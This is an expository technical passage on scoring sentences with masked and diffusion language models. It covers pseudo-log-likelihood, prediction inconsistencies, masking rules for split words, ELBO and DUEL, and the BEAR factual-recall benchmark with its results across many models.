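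In 1975, the statistician Julian Besag described the pseudolikelihood, which replaces the joint probability of many variables with the product of each variable's probability given all the others. This helps when computing the joint probability would require summing over too many possibilities. Salazar and colleagues point out that BERT's training roughly maximises the pseudolikelihood of its training text, since it raises the probability of masked tokens given the rest. A well-trained masked model should therefore give ordinary text high PLLs.

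They tested PLL first on speech recognition. For each recording, a recogniser proposed 100 transcripts, and a weighted language-model score helped choose among them. RoBERTa-large cut the share of wrong words from 7.26% to 5.05% on clear recordings and from 20.37% to 16.79% on difficult ones. A GPT-2 model of the same size cut it to 5.30% and 17.26%.

The other main test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable English and the other, which usually differs by one word, is not. A model gets a point for scoring the acceptable sentence higher. GPT-2 scored 82.6%, BERT-base 84.2% and RoBERTa-large 86.5%, compared with 88.6% for people. BERT-base did this with a third of GPT-2's parameters and less than half its training text. In one pair, "the pamphlets about Winston Churchill" is followed by either "have" or "has". GPT-2 predicts the verb right after the misleading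 singular "Churchill", and it scored "has" higher. BERT could also use the rest of the sentence, and it scored "have" higher. But PLL did worse than GPT-2's log-likelihood on sentences testing quantifiers, such as "at least" and "more than".

PLL is slow because every token needs its own pass through the network. Scoring an eight-token statement with 50 candidate answers takes about 400 passes, though a computer can run many of them in parallel. Salazar and colleagues proposed training a copy $q$ of the model to read the unmasked sentence and predict its PLL in a single pass, by minimising the squared error

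$$|\mathrm{PLL}(W) - q(W)|^2$$

On clear development recordings, a BERT model adapted to the speech data had an error rate of 4.37% with ordinary PLL and 4.61% with the learned version, which is slightly less accurate but much faster. The learned version is less suitable for a factual probe, where the true and false sentences can differ by one name and an error in the predicted total could reverse their order. It also requires training the model further, which a probe is supposed to avoid.

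### Why PLL is not a log-probability

A sentence's PLL is not its log-probability or a noisy estimate of it. In a language whose only sentences are "San Francisco", "Buenos Aires" and "Addis Ababa", all equally common, each word determines its partner. A perfect masked model therefore predicts every masked word with a probability of 1, and all three sentences have a PLL of 0. If these were log-probabilities, each sentence would have a probability of 1, and the probabilities would add up to 3. The real log-probability of each sentence is $\log\frac{1}{3}$, or about −1.10.

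For a text of two tokens $a$ and $b$, the size of the discrepancy follows from the definition of conditional probability. If the model's predictions all come from one joint distribution $p$, then

$$\mathrm{PLL}(a,b) = \log p(a \mid b) + \log p(b \mid a) = \log p(a,b) + \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The last term is the PMI of the two tokens, which is also the basis of the correction for ranked answers. PLL therefore adds a bonus for tokens that occur together more often than chance would predict, and this bonus offsets much of the penalty that an ordinary log-likelihood imposes on rare words.

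In an example from Salazar and colleagues, GPT-2 assigned "San Francisco" a log-probability of −8.693, of which −7.749 was for "San" as an opening word. RoBERTa-large gave it a PLL of −1.006, with only −0.006 for "San", since little else comes before "Francisco". The researchers considered this an advantage in speech recognition, where a language model should not override clear audio just because a name is rare. A factual probe could benefit in the same way, because a rare city can still be the right answer.

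Exponentiating each PLL and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all sentences of the same length gives proper probabilities. The sum has too many terms to compute, but it is the same for every sentence of that length, so leaving it out does not affect their ranking. The sums differ between lengths, so this argument does not justify comparing PLLs of sentences of different lengths. This is a problem for factual probes, whose candidate answers often differ in their number of tokens.

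### Predictions that contradict one another

The formula for two tokens assumed that the model's predictions fit a single joint distribution, but those of real masked models generally do not. Young, Chen and You (2023) explain why with an example in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*. A vocabulary of two words allows four two-word texts, whose probabilities add up to one, so three numbers determine the joint distribution. A causal model supplies exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model supplies four, because it predicts either position given either neighbour, and the fourth number can be inconsistent with the other three.

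For a text of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the joint distribution has $V^L - 1$ free numbers, and the single-mask predictions have

$$L\,(V^L - V^{L-1})$$

which is about $L$ times as many when the vocabulary is large. The surplus makes contradictions possible but doesn't prove that they occur. To look for them, Young and colleagues used sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", in the same sentence. Suppose a model makes these predictions for "____ are common pets":

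| Visible word | Prediction for the masked word |
| --- | --- |
| brown | cats 0.6, dogs 0.4 |
| dogs | brown 0.5, white 0.5 |
| cats | brown 0.4, white 0.6 |
| white | cats 0.5, dogs 0.5 |

In the top two rows, "brown cats" is 1.5 times as probable as "brown dogs", and "brown dogs" is as probable as "white dogs", so "brown cats" must be more probable than "white dogs". In the bottom two, "brown cats" is two thirds as probable as "white cats", and "white cats" is as probable as "white dogs", so "brown cats" must be less probable than "white dogs". The two pairs of rows contradict each other, although each row is a valid distribution.

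In a consistent model, any seven of the eight probabilities determine the eighth. Across 7,431 such sets from web text, the log-probability calculated from the other seven differed from the model's own prediction by an average of 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. A gap of 0.8 means that one probability is more than twice the other. Young and colleagues call their automatic method of choosing word pairs "somewhat unprincipled", so another selection could give a different average.

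They also tested UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters that learned partly by filling in masked passages. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, two different masking patterns for the same question led it to different answers 14% of the time on average. MMLU includes reasoning questions as well as factual ones, so this result is weak evidence about factual recall in particular.

*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) examines how good a joint distribution can be built from BERT's predictions. It masks only two tokens per sentence, so that the distributions can be calculated exactly. One construction treats the two tokens as independent given the rest of the sentence. Another multiplies the two single-mask probabilities and normalises the product, which is what PLL would amount to for two tokens. A third searches for the joint distribution whose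 conditional predictions are closest to BERT's.

The table gives each construction's perplexity on pairs of adjacent tokens from sentences in two standard datasets. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Independent | Normalised product | Closest joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 74.7 | 126.1 | 21.6 |
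| BERT-base, XSUM | 39.3 | 47.6 | 8.4 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 104.1 | 93.3 | 15.6 |
| BERT-large, XSUM | 103.9 | 36.7 | 6.6 |

The PLL-style product did worse than treating neighbouring words as independent for BERT-base, but better for BERT-large. The closest joint distribution did far better than both in every row, but finding it requires more than 28,000 runs of the model for each pair, so it can't replace PLL for scoring whole sentences.

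Masking two adjacent tokens and filling them in either order can also expose a contradiction. The probability of the first token times that of the second given the first should equal the product obtained by starting with the second. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, compared the two products, partly on news articles published after the models' training. Every model they examined was inconsistent, though larger masked models were less so. Causal models, which they instructed to fill in the gaps, showed even larger discrepancies. This is consistent with the counting argument, which applies to a causal model that predicts each next token in an unchanged text. The two filling orders give the model different prompts, so its answers need not agree.

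A tester can still rank sentences by pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), but a masked model has no single sentence probability that a better formula could recover. The tester has to choose which tokens to hide at each step, and different choices can produce different rankings.

### Words in pieces

That decision matters most for words that the tokenizer splits. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, use the sentence "The traveler lost the souvenir". BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". Even if a souvenir is a surprising thing to lose, each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so the original PLL gives the word far too high a score.

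They compared the original with two variants. All three fit one formula, where $s_{w,t}$ is the $t$-th token of word $w$ in the sentence $S$:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(s_{w,t} \mid S \setminus H_{w,t})$$

The variants differ only in $H_{w,t}$, the set of tokens to hide when scoring $s_{w,t}$:

- Original: $H_{w,t} = \{s_{w,t}\}$, the token itself.
- Within-word: $H_{w,t} = \{s_{w,t}, \dots, s_{w,|w|}\}$, the token and all later tokens of the same word.
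- Whole-word: $H_{w,t} = \{s_{w,1}, \dots, s_{w,|w|}\}$, every token of the word.

The rest of the sentence stays visible in all three. The table shows which pieces of "souvenir" are visible as the model predicts each one.

| Variant | Predicting "so" | Predicting "##uven" | Predicting "##ir" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | ____ ##uven ##ir | so ____ ##ir | so ##uven ____ |
| Within-word | ____ ____ ____ | so ____ ____ | so ##uven ____ |
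| Whole-word | ____ ____ ____ | ____ ____ ____ | ____ ____ ____ |

The choice can reverse the answer to a factual question. Take Togo again, which is "To" and "##go" in cased BERT. Assume that "Ghana" is a single token, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.3 in "Accra is in ____". Assume also that "To" has a probability of 0.7 when "##go" is visible and 0.05 when it is not, and that "##go" has a probability of 0.6 after "To" and 0.04 when both pieces are hidden. Counting only the terms for the country, the scores are:

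| Variant | Ghana | Togo | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −1.20 | −0.87 | Togo |
| Within-word | −1.20 | −3.51 | Ghana |
| Whole-word | −1.20 | −6.21 | Ghana |

Under the original rule, the wrong country, Togo, gets the highest score because its name is split into two pieces and each makes the other easier to predict. The whole-word rule gets this question right but overcorrects. It scores "##go" without taking into account that the word starts with "To", which lowers Togo's score. It would lower the score just as much in a question about Lomé, where Togo is the right answer.

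Kauf and Ivanova judged the variants by three properties they expected a sentence score to have. Their main data were 782 pairs of short sentences describing plausible or implausible events. BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6% of the words in these sentences.

- Longer sentences should be less probable on average. With the original PLL, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher. Both variants restored the expected relation.
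- Common words should score higher than rare ones in a neutral sentence such as "My word is ____". The original PLL overrated rare words, which the tokenizer is more likely to split. Scores followed word frequency most closely with within-word masking.
- Scores should agree to some extent with GPT-2's log-likelihoods. The correlation was very low for the original PLL and much higher for both variants, with within-word masking slightly ahead.

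The same trends appeared in two larger collections of text, but more weakly, because BERT's tokenizer splits only 8% of the words there.

The results on frequency and on GPT-2 are persuasive only if we assume that PLL should behave like a log-likelihood, but Salazar and colleagues had praised PLL because it did not penalise rare expressions such as "San Francisco". A better argument for the correction is that the way a vocabulary splits words is arbitrary. Uncased BERT has "togo" as one token, so the original PLL would give the name a bonus in cased BERT but not in uncased BERT, regardless of what either model had learned about Togo.

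Within-word masking also leaves part of the problem unsolved. "San Francisco" is two words, so "Francisco" remains visible when the model predicts "San", and the score is the same as with the original rule. For "Bandar Seri Begawan", the score can change only if one of the three words is split into pieces. This is a limitation for a factual probe, because many answers are names of several words. Kauf and Ivanova also mention that the number of masks reveals the word's length, a limitation shared by the methods for filling several blanks.

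They repeated the BLiMP test with all three rules and, in an appendix, with a fourth that hides the token and everything after it in the sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Within-word | Whole-word | All later tokens hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 79.3 |
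| RoBERTa-large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 80.4 |

Within-word masking did best for every model, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The gains are small because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so most of the inflation in their scores cancels out. Candidate answers in a factual probe can be completely different words, so the masking rule could make a larger difference there.

The last column shows accuracy when the causal chain rule is applied to a masked model. BERT's accuracy falls close to the 50% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that BERT was trained on text with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction, so it rarely saw sentences that were mostly masks. This can't be the whole explanation, since RoBERTa was trained in a similar way and did much better.

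### Models trained at every masking level

A newer family of models does get that practice. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe masked diffusion as BERT's training with a random masking rate. In one training example the model may have to restore a few tokens, and in another nearly all of them. To write text, it starts from a row of masks, predicts all of them, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats until no masks remain. Open models of this kind include LLaDA, in sizes from 8 to 100 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion. (Google's Gemma Diffusion replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks.)

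The usual score for these models is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is also their training objective. For a text $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M_t} \log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right] \le \log p(x)$$

Here $t$ is a masking rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $x_t$ is the text after masking each token with probability $t$, $M_t$ is the set of masked positions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices. *DiffScore* (2026) explains that a text of $L$ tokens has about $tL$ masks, so dividing by $t$ gives every masking level the same weight per token. PLL uses only the easiest level, where one token is masked and the rest are visible.

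The ELBO can also be described more simply, as an average over all the orders in which a sentence's tokens can be revealed one at a time. For each order, we add up the log-probability the model gives each token just before it is revealed. The model predicts each token only from those already revealed, so the ELBO avoids the double counting in PLL.

The average of a text's log probabilities over different orders is a lower bound on its log probability, because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average. Suppose a two-token text has a probability of 0.4 when the model fills it in from left to right and 0.1 from right to left. If the model picks one of the two orders at random, the text's probability is the average, 0.25, which has a logarithm of −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is lower, at −1.61.

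This gap exists only because the two orders disagree. If the model's predictions fitted one joint distribution, every order would give the same product and the ELBO would equal the log-probability. In *Path-Dependent Denoising*, Kim (2026) proves that a perfectly trained masked diffusion model would have this property, but sees no reason for real networks to have it exactly. The inconsistency found in BERT and RoBERTa can therefore occur here too and make the bound loose.

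Testers can compute the exact average over all masks only for very short texts. For longer texts, they use a Monte Carlo estimate, drawing masks at random and averaging the results. The estimate can be very noisy. With ten tokens and a masking rate of 1%, about nine draws in ten contain no mask and contribute nothing, while the result of a draw with one mask is multiplied by 100. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes an equivalent, less noisy version that draws the number of masked tokens at random instead of a masking rate.

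*Dual-objective Language Models* reports that an accurate estimate still needed at least 256 draws even with evenly spaced masking rates, which its authors call "unbearably slow". They used a semi-autoregressive PLL instead, which masks the token being scored and the next few tokens, $n$ in all:

$$\sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, \text{$n$ masks}, w_{i+n}, \dots)$$

Here $c$ is the question or other context, which is always visible, and $w$ is the completion being scored. With $n = 1$, this is ordinary PLL on the completion. A larger $n$ hides the later pieces of a split word, as within-word masking does, but can also hide the words that follow. With $n = 3$, the model would predict "Bandar" with both "Seri" and "Begawan" hidden.

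The paper says that PLL was "more than ten times faster while being more accurate" than the Monte Carlo estimate. This claim is based on a comparison across five tasks, using one model of 470 million parameters trained half as a causal model and half as a masked diffusion model. The table shows this comparison beside the paper's separate results for one and six masks. A score of 0 means chance performance, and 100 means all answers were correct.

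| Task | Monte Carlo ELBO | PLL, one mask | PLL, six masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | 27.1 | 18.7 | 26.3 |
| BLiMP | 56.5 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 32.7 | 29.4 | 34.1 |
| HellaSwag | 21.3 | 29.8 | 26.4 |
| PIQA | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.8 |

The published PLL score for each task is the better of the one-mask and six-mask results, which favours PLL a little. But six masks alone beat the Monte Carlo estimate on four of the five tasks, and one mask alone beat it on three. The two PLL runs took about 2 hours and the Monte Carlo run took 12, so the claimed tenfold saving seems to refer to a single PLL run. The saving for the combined score was about sixfold. "More accurate" here means that the model picked more right answers, not that PLL came closer to the text's true log-probability, which PLL doesn't estimate.

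### Exact likelihood for a fixed order

Random orders also differ from how these models usually generate text. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading masked diffusion models choose the next position by a fixed rule, such as taking the one where the model's top prediction has the highest probability. The ELBO, which assumes random orders, therefore describes a way of generating text that hardly anyone uses.

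A fixed rule also makes an exact calculation possible. Given the tokens revealed so far, it allows only one next step, so a text can arise in only one order and the sum over all orders shrinks to a single term. DUEL finds that order by replaying the generation:

1. Mask the whole text to be scored.
2. Run the model and use the rule to choose which position or positions to reveal.
3. Add the log-probabilities of the true tokens at those positions to the total.
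4. Reveal the true tokens, and repeat from step 2 until no masks remain.

The result is the exact log-probability that the model, using that rule, would generate the text. A different rule defines a different distribution, so it can give the same text a different log-probability. If the rule goes left to right, the calculation is the chain rule used for causal models, with which BERT scored close to chance on BLiMP. The method doesn't work for models that choose positions at random or mask tokens again after revealing them.

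Turok and colleagues scored six multiple-choice benchmarks with the eight-billion-parameter LLaDA. They compared a 128-draw estimate of the ELBO with DUEL, which revealed one token at a time under each of two rules. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | What it tests | ELBO | DUEL, most confident first | DUEL, left to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuTual | Reasoning about dialogue | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
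| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| LSAT-RC | Reading comprehension | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| LSAT-LR | Logical reasoning | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a passage | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |

DUEL scored higher on all six tasks, with the largest gain, 9.7 points, on LSAT-RC under the left-to-right rule. Under LLaDA's default rule, which reveals the most confident predictions first, the largest gain was 4.9 points. The average gain was 4.2 points with the left-to-right rule and 2.5 with the default. So matching the score to the model's usual order of writing helped, but less than going left to right. DUEL also gave better-calibrated probabilities for the answers.

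Some of the ELBO's deficit may be sampling noise. The comparison used 128 draws, LLaDA's default, and *Dual-objective Language Models* found that its own models needed at least twice as many. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* calls the bound tight in practice, while Turok and colleagues call it loose. On Wikipedia text, switching from the ELBO to DUEL lowered LLaDA's perplexity from 15.29 to 14.50. This modest drop also includes the effect of using a different order. Both descriptions can be fair, because an error that is small per token can still reverse the ranking of two closely matched answers.

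None of the six tasks tests factual recall. Turok and colleagues kept only tasks whose answers average about 18 tokens or more, because the order in which tokens are revealed makes little difference in shorter answers. If the question is visible and the answer is one token, such as "Kampala" in the earlier examples, there is only one possible order, and the ELBO is the exact log-probability. The score of a complete statement of eight or ten tokens can vary more with the order, and DUEL would need at most one pass per token to compute it.

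The evidence for the PLL variants also lacks a direct test of factual knowledge. Salazar and colleagues tested speech, translation and grammar, and Kauf and Ivanova tested descriptions of events and grammar. The closest to a factual test in any of these comparisons is ARC-Easy, whose school science questions require some facts as well as reasoning. It is also the only task on which the Monte Carlo estimate beat PLL, by less than a point.

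## BEAR in 2024: one test for causal and masked models

BEAR tests factual recall directly, using the same questions for causal and masked models. Wiland and colleagues at Humboldt University in Berlin published it in June 2024. The name stands for Benchmark for Evaluating Associative Reasoning, although the questions require recall more than reasoning.

### From a fact to a score

Each relation in BEAR has three templates and a fixed candidate set. Testing a model on one fact with one template takes four steps:

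1. Put the subject and each candidate into the template, which gives one complete statement per candidate.
2. Score every statement. The score is the log-likelihood for a causal model, and the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) with within-word masking for a masked model.
3. Take the candidate with the highest-scoring statement as the model's answer.
4. Give the model a point if that answer is correct.

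The model's accuracy with that template is the share of facts that earn a point. The BEAR score is the mean accuracy across the three templates. Every fact counts equally, whereas Petroni and colleagues gave every relation in LAMA equal weight.

Wiland and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four candidate answers for the capital of Uganda. The last column of the table shows the softmax of the answers' scores.

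| Statement | Log-likelihood | Share after softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 0.65 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 0.26 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 0.07 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 0.02 |

The Kampala statement ranks first, so the model gets a point. The BEAR score uses only the ranking, but researchers also read the shares as a measure of the model's confidence. A share of 0.65 means 65% of the four statements' combined probability. The Kampala statement's own probability is only about 0.002.

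The argument for scoring the whole statement is short. If $t$ is the template with the subject filled in and $a_i$ is a candidate, then

$$\log p(a_i \mid t) = \log p(a_i, t) - \log p(t)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so ranking the complete statements also ranks the answers given the rest of the sentence. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for causal models. For masked models the equation is only an analogy, because a PLL is not a log-probability. The two kinds of score also have different scales, but this doesn't matter because BEAR only compares scores from the same model.

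Whole-statement scoring lets the answer appear anywhere in the sentence. In one template for the capital-of relation, "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", the answer is the country, Y. A causal model has to predict "Uganda" before it has read "Kampala", but its score for the whole statement also includes the probability of "Kampala" after "Uganda has its governmental seat in". That probability should be much higher than the probability of "Kampala" after "Peru has its governmental seat in".

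### Building the questions

Wiland and colleagues started with the 234 relations in KAMEL. Two of them went through the list independently, discussed their disagreements and removed two thirds of the relations. They dropped the relation between people and their place of residence because people move, so the test would favour models whose training text came from the same period. They dropped the materials that objects consist of because Wikidata often lists only the main ones. They dropped the country relation because its subjects include ships, websites, events and much else, so no template suits them all. They removed other relations because they had too few usable answers.

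They then took facts for the remaining relations from a January 2022 copy of Wikidata. The table matches their main decisions to the faults they wanted to avoid.

| Fault in earlier tests | Decision for BEAR |
| --- | --- |
| Answers could be only one token long | Score complete statements, with answers of any length |
| Antarctica was the answer to 72% of LAMA's continent questions | Use every answer to a relation equally often |
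| Some names contained the answer, as in "Apple Watch" | Remove subjects whose names resemble the answer |
| Several answers were right but the data listed one | Keep only relations with one right answer per subject |
| Many subjects were obscure, such as small Antarctic islands | Prefer entities with Wikipedia pages in several languages |
| Seven of WIKI-UNI's 41 relations supplied over half its facts | Use roughly the same number of facts for each relation |
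| LAMA had one template per relation | Write three |

OpenAI's GPT-4 flagged answers that didn't belong, such as "president" in a list of named heads of government, and the researchers decided each case. GPT-4 also suggested templates and checked their grammar with five random subject–answer pairs per relation.

The result was BEAR-big, with 40,916 facts in 78 relations. Because it took so long to run, Wiland and colleagues also made a smaller version, called BEAR, with 7,731 facts in 60 relations. They removed entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, and reviewed the rest by hand. In 46 of the relations, several subjects share each answer. These relations each have 5 to 25 candidate answers and about 150 facts. The other 14 are one-to-one relations with 60 facts and 60 candidates each, so their questions are much harder to guess than the four-way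 example about Uganda.

The name filter compares spellings, so it catches "Apple Watch" but not a personal name that suggests a nationality. BEAR does not use Poerner and colleagues' second filter, which was meant for such names, so a model can still guess some birthplaces from the name.

To see how many errors remained, the researchers checked 100 random facts from BEAR-big and 100 from T-REx against other sources. They confirmed 96 of the BEAR-big facts and 97 of the T-REx facts, so wrong facts are about equally rare in both. But fewer questions in BEAR-big had more than one correct answer among the candidates, about 11% compared with about 35% in T-REx. Part of this improvement comes from BEAR-big's shorter candidate lists. The candidates for T-REx were BERT's entire vocabulary, which is more likely to include a second correct answer.

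Even 11% can affect scores, since a model can lose a point by ranking another true statement higher. The smaller BEAR was filtered more and probably has fewer of these problems, but the check did not cover it.

### What 22 models scored

Wiland and colleagues tested 16 causal and 6 masked models. Random guessing would score 4.7%. The table shows some of the larger models, all of them causal.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | BEAR score (%) |
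| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 13 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 | 63.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 2024 | 2 | 51.5 |
| OPT-30B | 2022 | 30 | 47.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2022 | 6.7 | 43.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2022 | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 26.2 |

Larger models scored higher in every family, but Gemma 2B beat OPT-30B, which has 15 times as many parameters. Among models of about seven billion parameters, the best score rose by more than 20 points between 2022 and 2023. On BEAR-big, where chance is 2.5%, Llama 2 13B scored 42.0%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on BEAR-big as on BEAR, so the smaller version seems adequate for comparing them. These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so 66.9% is not an estimate of what the largest current models know.

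### Do masked models have an advantage?

Wiland and colleagues compared models of similar size and saw "a slight advantage of masked over causal LMs". They suggested that models may capture facts better when trained with context on both sides. The table shows the English models in the two sizes where this comparison is possible.

| Parameters (millions) | Masked models | Causal models |
| --- | --- | --- |
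| 109–137 | BERT-base 18.4, RoBERTa-base 16.4 | OPT-125M 16.4, GPT-2 13.5 |
| 335–355 | RoBERTa-large 21.5, BERT-large 19.9 | OPT-350M 19.6, GPT-2 medium 19.0 |

The masked models score higher on average. RoBERTa-large leads GPT-2 medium by 2.5 points, and BERT-base leads the smallest GPT-2 by 4.9. With 7,731 questions, the sampling error of a score near 20% is about half a point, so these gaps are unlikely to be luck. But OPT-125M and GPT-2 are both causal and differ by 2.9 points, while RoBERTa-base and OPT-125M tie. The multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models are also masked, and they scored 11.4% and 14.3%, which is low for their size. Wiland and colleagues attribute this to the models being trained on many languages while BEAR's questions are in English.

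Training data is the bigger problem for the claim. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on Wikipedia, unlike GPT-2. BEAR's facts come from Wikidata, and its creators used Wikipedia pages to decide which entities were well known. They concede that this probably favours models trained on Wikipedia. The effect can be large. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2 medium's design on Wikipedia alone. It scored 30.4%, which is 11.4 points above the original GPT-2 medium and more than four times RoBERTa-large's lead. We therefore can't tell from the 2024 scores whether masked training is better for learning facts.

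Comparing masked and causal models fairly requires training them on the same text. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in their training objective and in whether they could use the text on both sides of a word. The causal models did much better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered from memory. The masked models did better on two sets of science questions, including ARC, where the 400-million-parameter masked model scored 35.6% and the causal one 33.6%.

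This is evidence against a general advantage for masked models, but the test format was hard for them. Weller and colleagues put three mask tokens at the end of the text and had the model fill in the first one repeatedly. The TriviaQA gap may partly reflect the difficulty of generating an answer this way. Running BEAR on the same pairs of models would remove that difficulty, because neither model would have to generate text.

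### Scores for newer models

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, ran BEAR on more recent models. They added two templates per relation, and most of the older models scored slightly lower than in 2024. RoBERTa-large, for instance, went from 21.5% to 21.1%. The table therefore uses only the 2026 figures.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
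| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 | 21.1 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 335 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Causal | 812 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Causal | 800 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Causal | 1,000 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Causal | 9,000 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Causal | 12,000 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Causal | 8,000 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Causal | 7,000 | 62.4 |

ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, scored less than a point higher than RoBERTa-large, which dates from 2019. It also slightly outscored Qwen3.5-0.8B, a causal model more than twice its size, though their training data differed. More surprisingly, Qwen3.5-0.8B barely beat GPT-2 large, also from 2019. Gemma 3 12B did worse than the older and smaller Gemma 7B.

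One possible reason is instruction tuning, additional training that teaches a model to follow users' requests. The Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models in the table had all gone through this training, which may change the probabilities they give to plain statements. It can't be the whole explanation, since the tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched the untuned Gemma 7B. Developers may also have used the newer models' limited capacity for other languages or for skills that BEAR doesn't test. The scores alone can't separate these possible causes.

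Anyone can run the same test with LM-PUB-QUIZ, a free Python package (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025). The user names a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the package downloads it and scores the statements. It can also repeat the test during training or use other sets of facts. The project's website has a public leaderboard that lists each model's type, number of parameters, number of training tokens and BEAR score. The token counts are useful because the number of parameters alone is a poor basis for comparison. In the site's example run, GPT-2 scores 14.95% with a single template, compared with an average of 13.5% over three, so comparing scores requires checking how many templates each one used.

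The package can break a score down by subject area, relation or single question. Ploner and colleagues looked at the continent relation, which was very lopsided in LAMA but has six equally common answers in BEAR. Mistral 7B got 98% right, GPT-2 62% and RoBERTa-base 45%, although RoBERTa-base beats GPT-2 overall.

The researchers then replaced the place names with phrases such as "it" and "the region", so that only the template could influence the answer. RoBERTa-base favoured South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 and Mistral favoured Europe. Mistral's preference was stronger than GPT-2's, yet it almost always answered correctly when given real place names. A bias from the wording therefore reduces accuracy very little if the model has learned enough about the subject to overcome it.

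### Does the score reflect what a model has read?

If BEAR measures learned facts, a model trained on little text about the world in general should score poorly. Wiland and colleagues tested this with BioGPT, which has GPT-2's design but was trained on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers.

| Design | Trained on web text | Trained on biomedical abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 19.0 | 10.8 |
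| GPT-2 XL | 26.2 | 13.6 |

The biomedical models lost about half of the score, so a large part of it depends on what a model has read. But both scored at least twice the 4.7% expected by chance. Some of their right answers may be real knowledge, since medical papers mention countries, diseases and species, while others are probably good guesses from names. The original GPT-2, with 13.5%, did no better than the larger BioGPT, and XLM-RoBERTa-base, with 11.4%, was barely ahead of the smaller BioGPT, so scores in this range are weak evidence of general factual knowledge.

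Wording still matters as well. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base on the capital-of relation with each of its three templates.

| Template | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| [X] is the capital of [Y]. | 63 |
| [Y] has its governmental seat in [X]. | 20 |
| [X] serves as the capital of [Y]. | 65 |

A few countries have their government outside the official capital, but far too few to explain a drop of more than 40 points. The Llama 2 models showed no such drop. Wiland and colleagues suspect that BERT, which learned mainly from Wikipedia, had seen too little variety in writing styles, but they did not test this.

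Such swings hardly show in the overall results. BERT-base's score has a standard error of only 0.4 points across the templates. The order of a relation's templates is arbitrary, so a bad second template for one relation coincides with a good one for another, and over 60 relations the differences largely cancel. The small error means that the overall score is stable, but the model's answers to single questions may not be. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of methods for tracing what a model learned back to its training text, uses a stricter standard, counting a fact as learned only if the correct answer ranks first with all three templates.

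### Where Llama 2 went wrong

Wiland and colleagues also published a random selection of mistakes by Llama 2 13B, the best of the 22 models they tested. Six of the mistakes follow, with the softmax shares in brackets.

| Statement the model ranked first | Statement BEAR counts as correct |
| --- | --- |
| Kazım Ayvaz passed away in Turkey. (0.60) | … in Sweden. (0.01) |
| Elidir Fawr is part of the Massif Central. (0.22) | … the Snowdonia. (0.20) |
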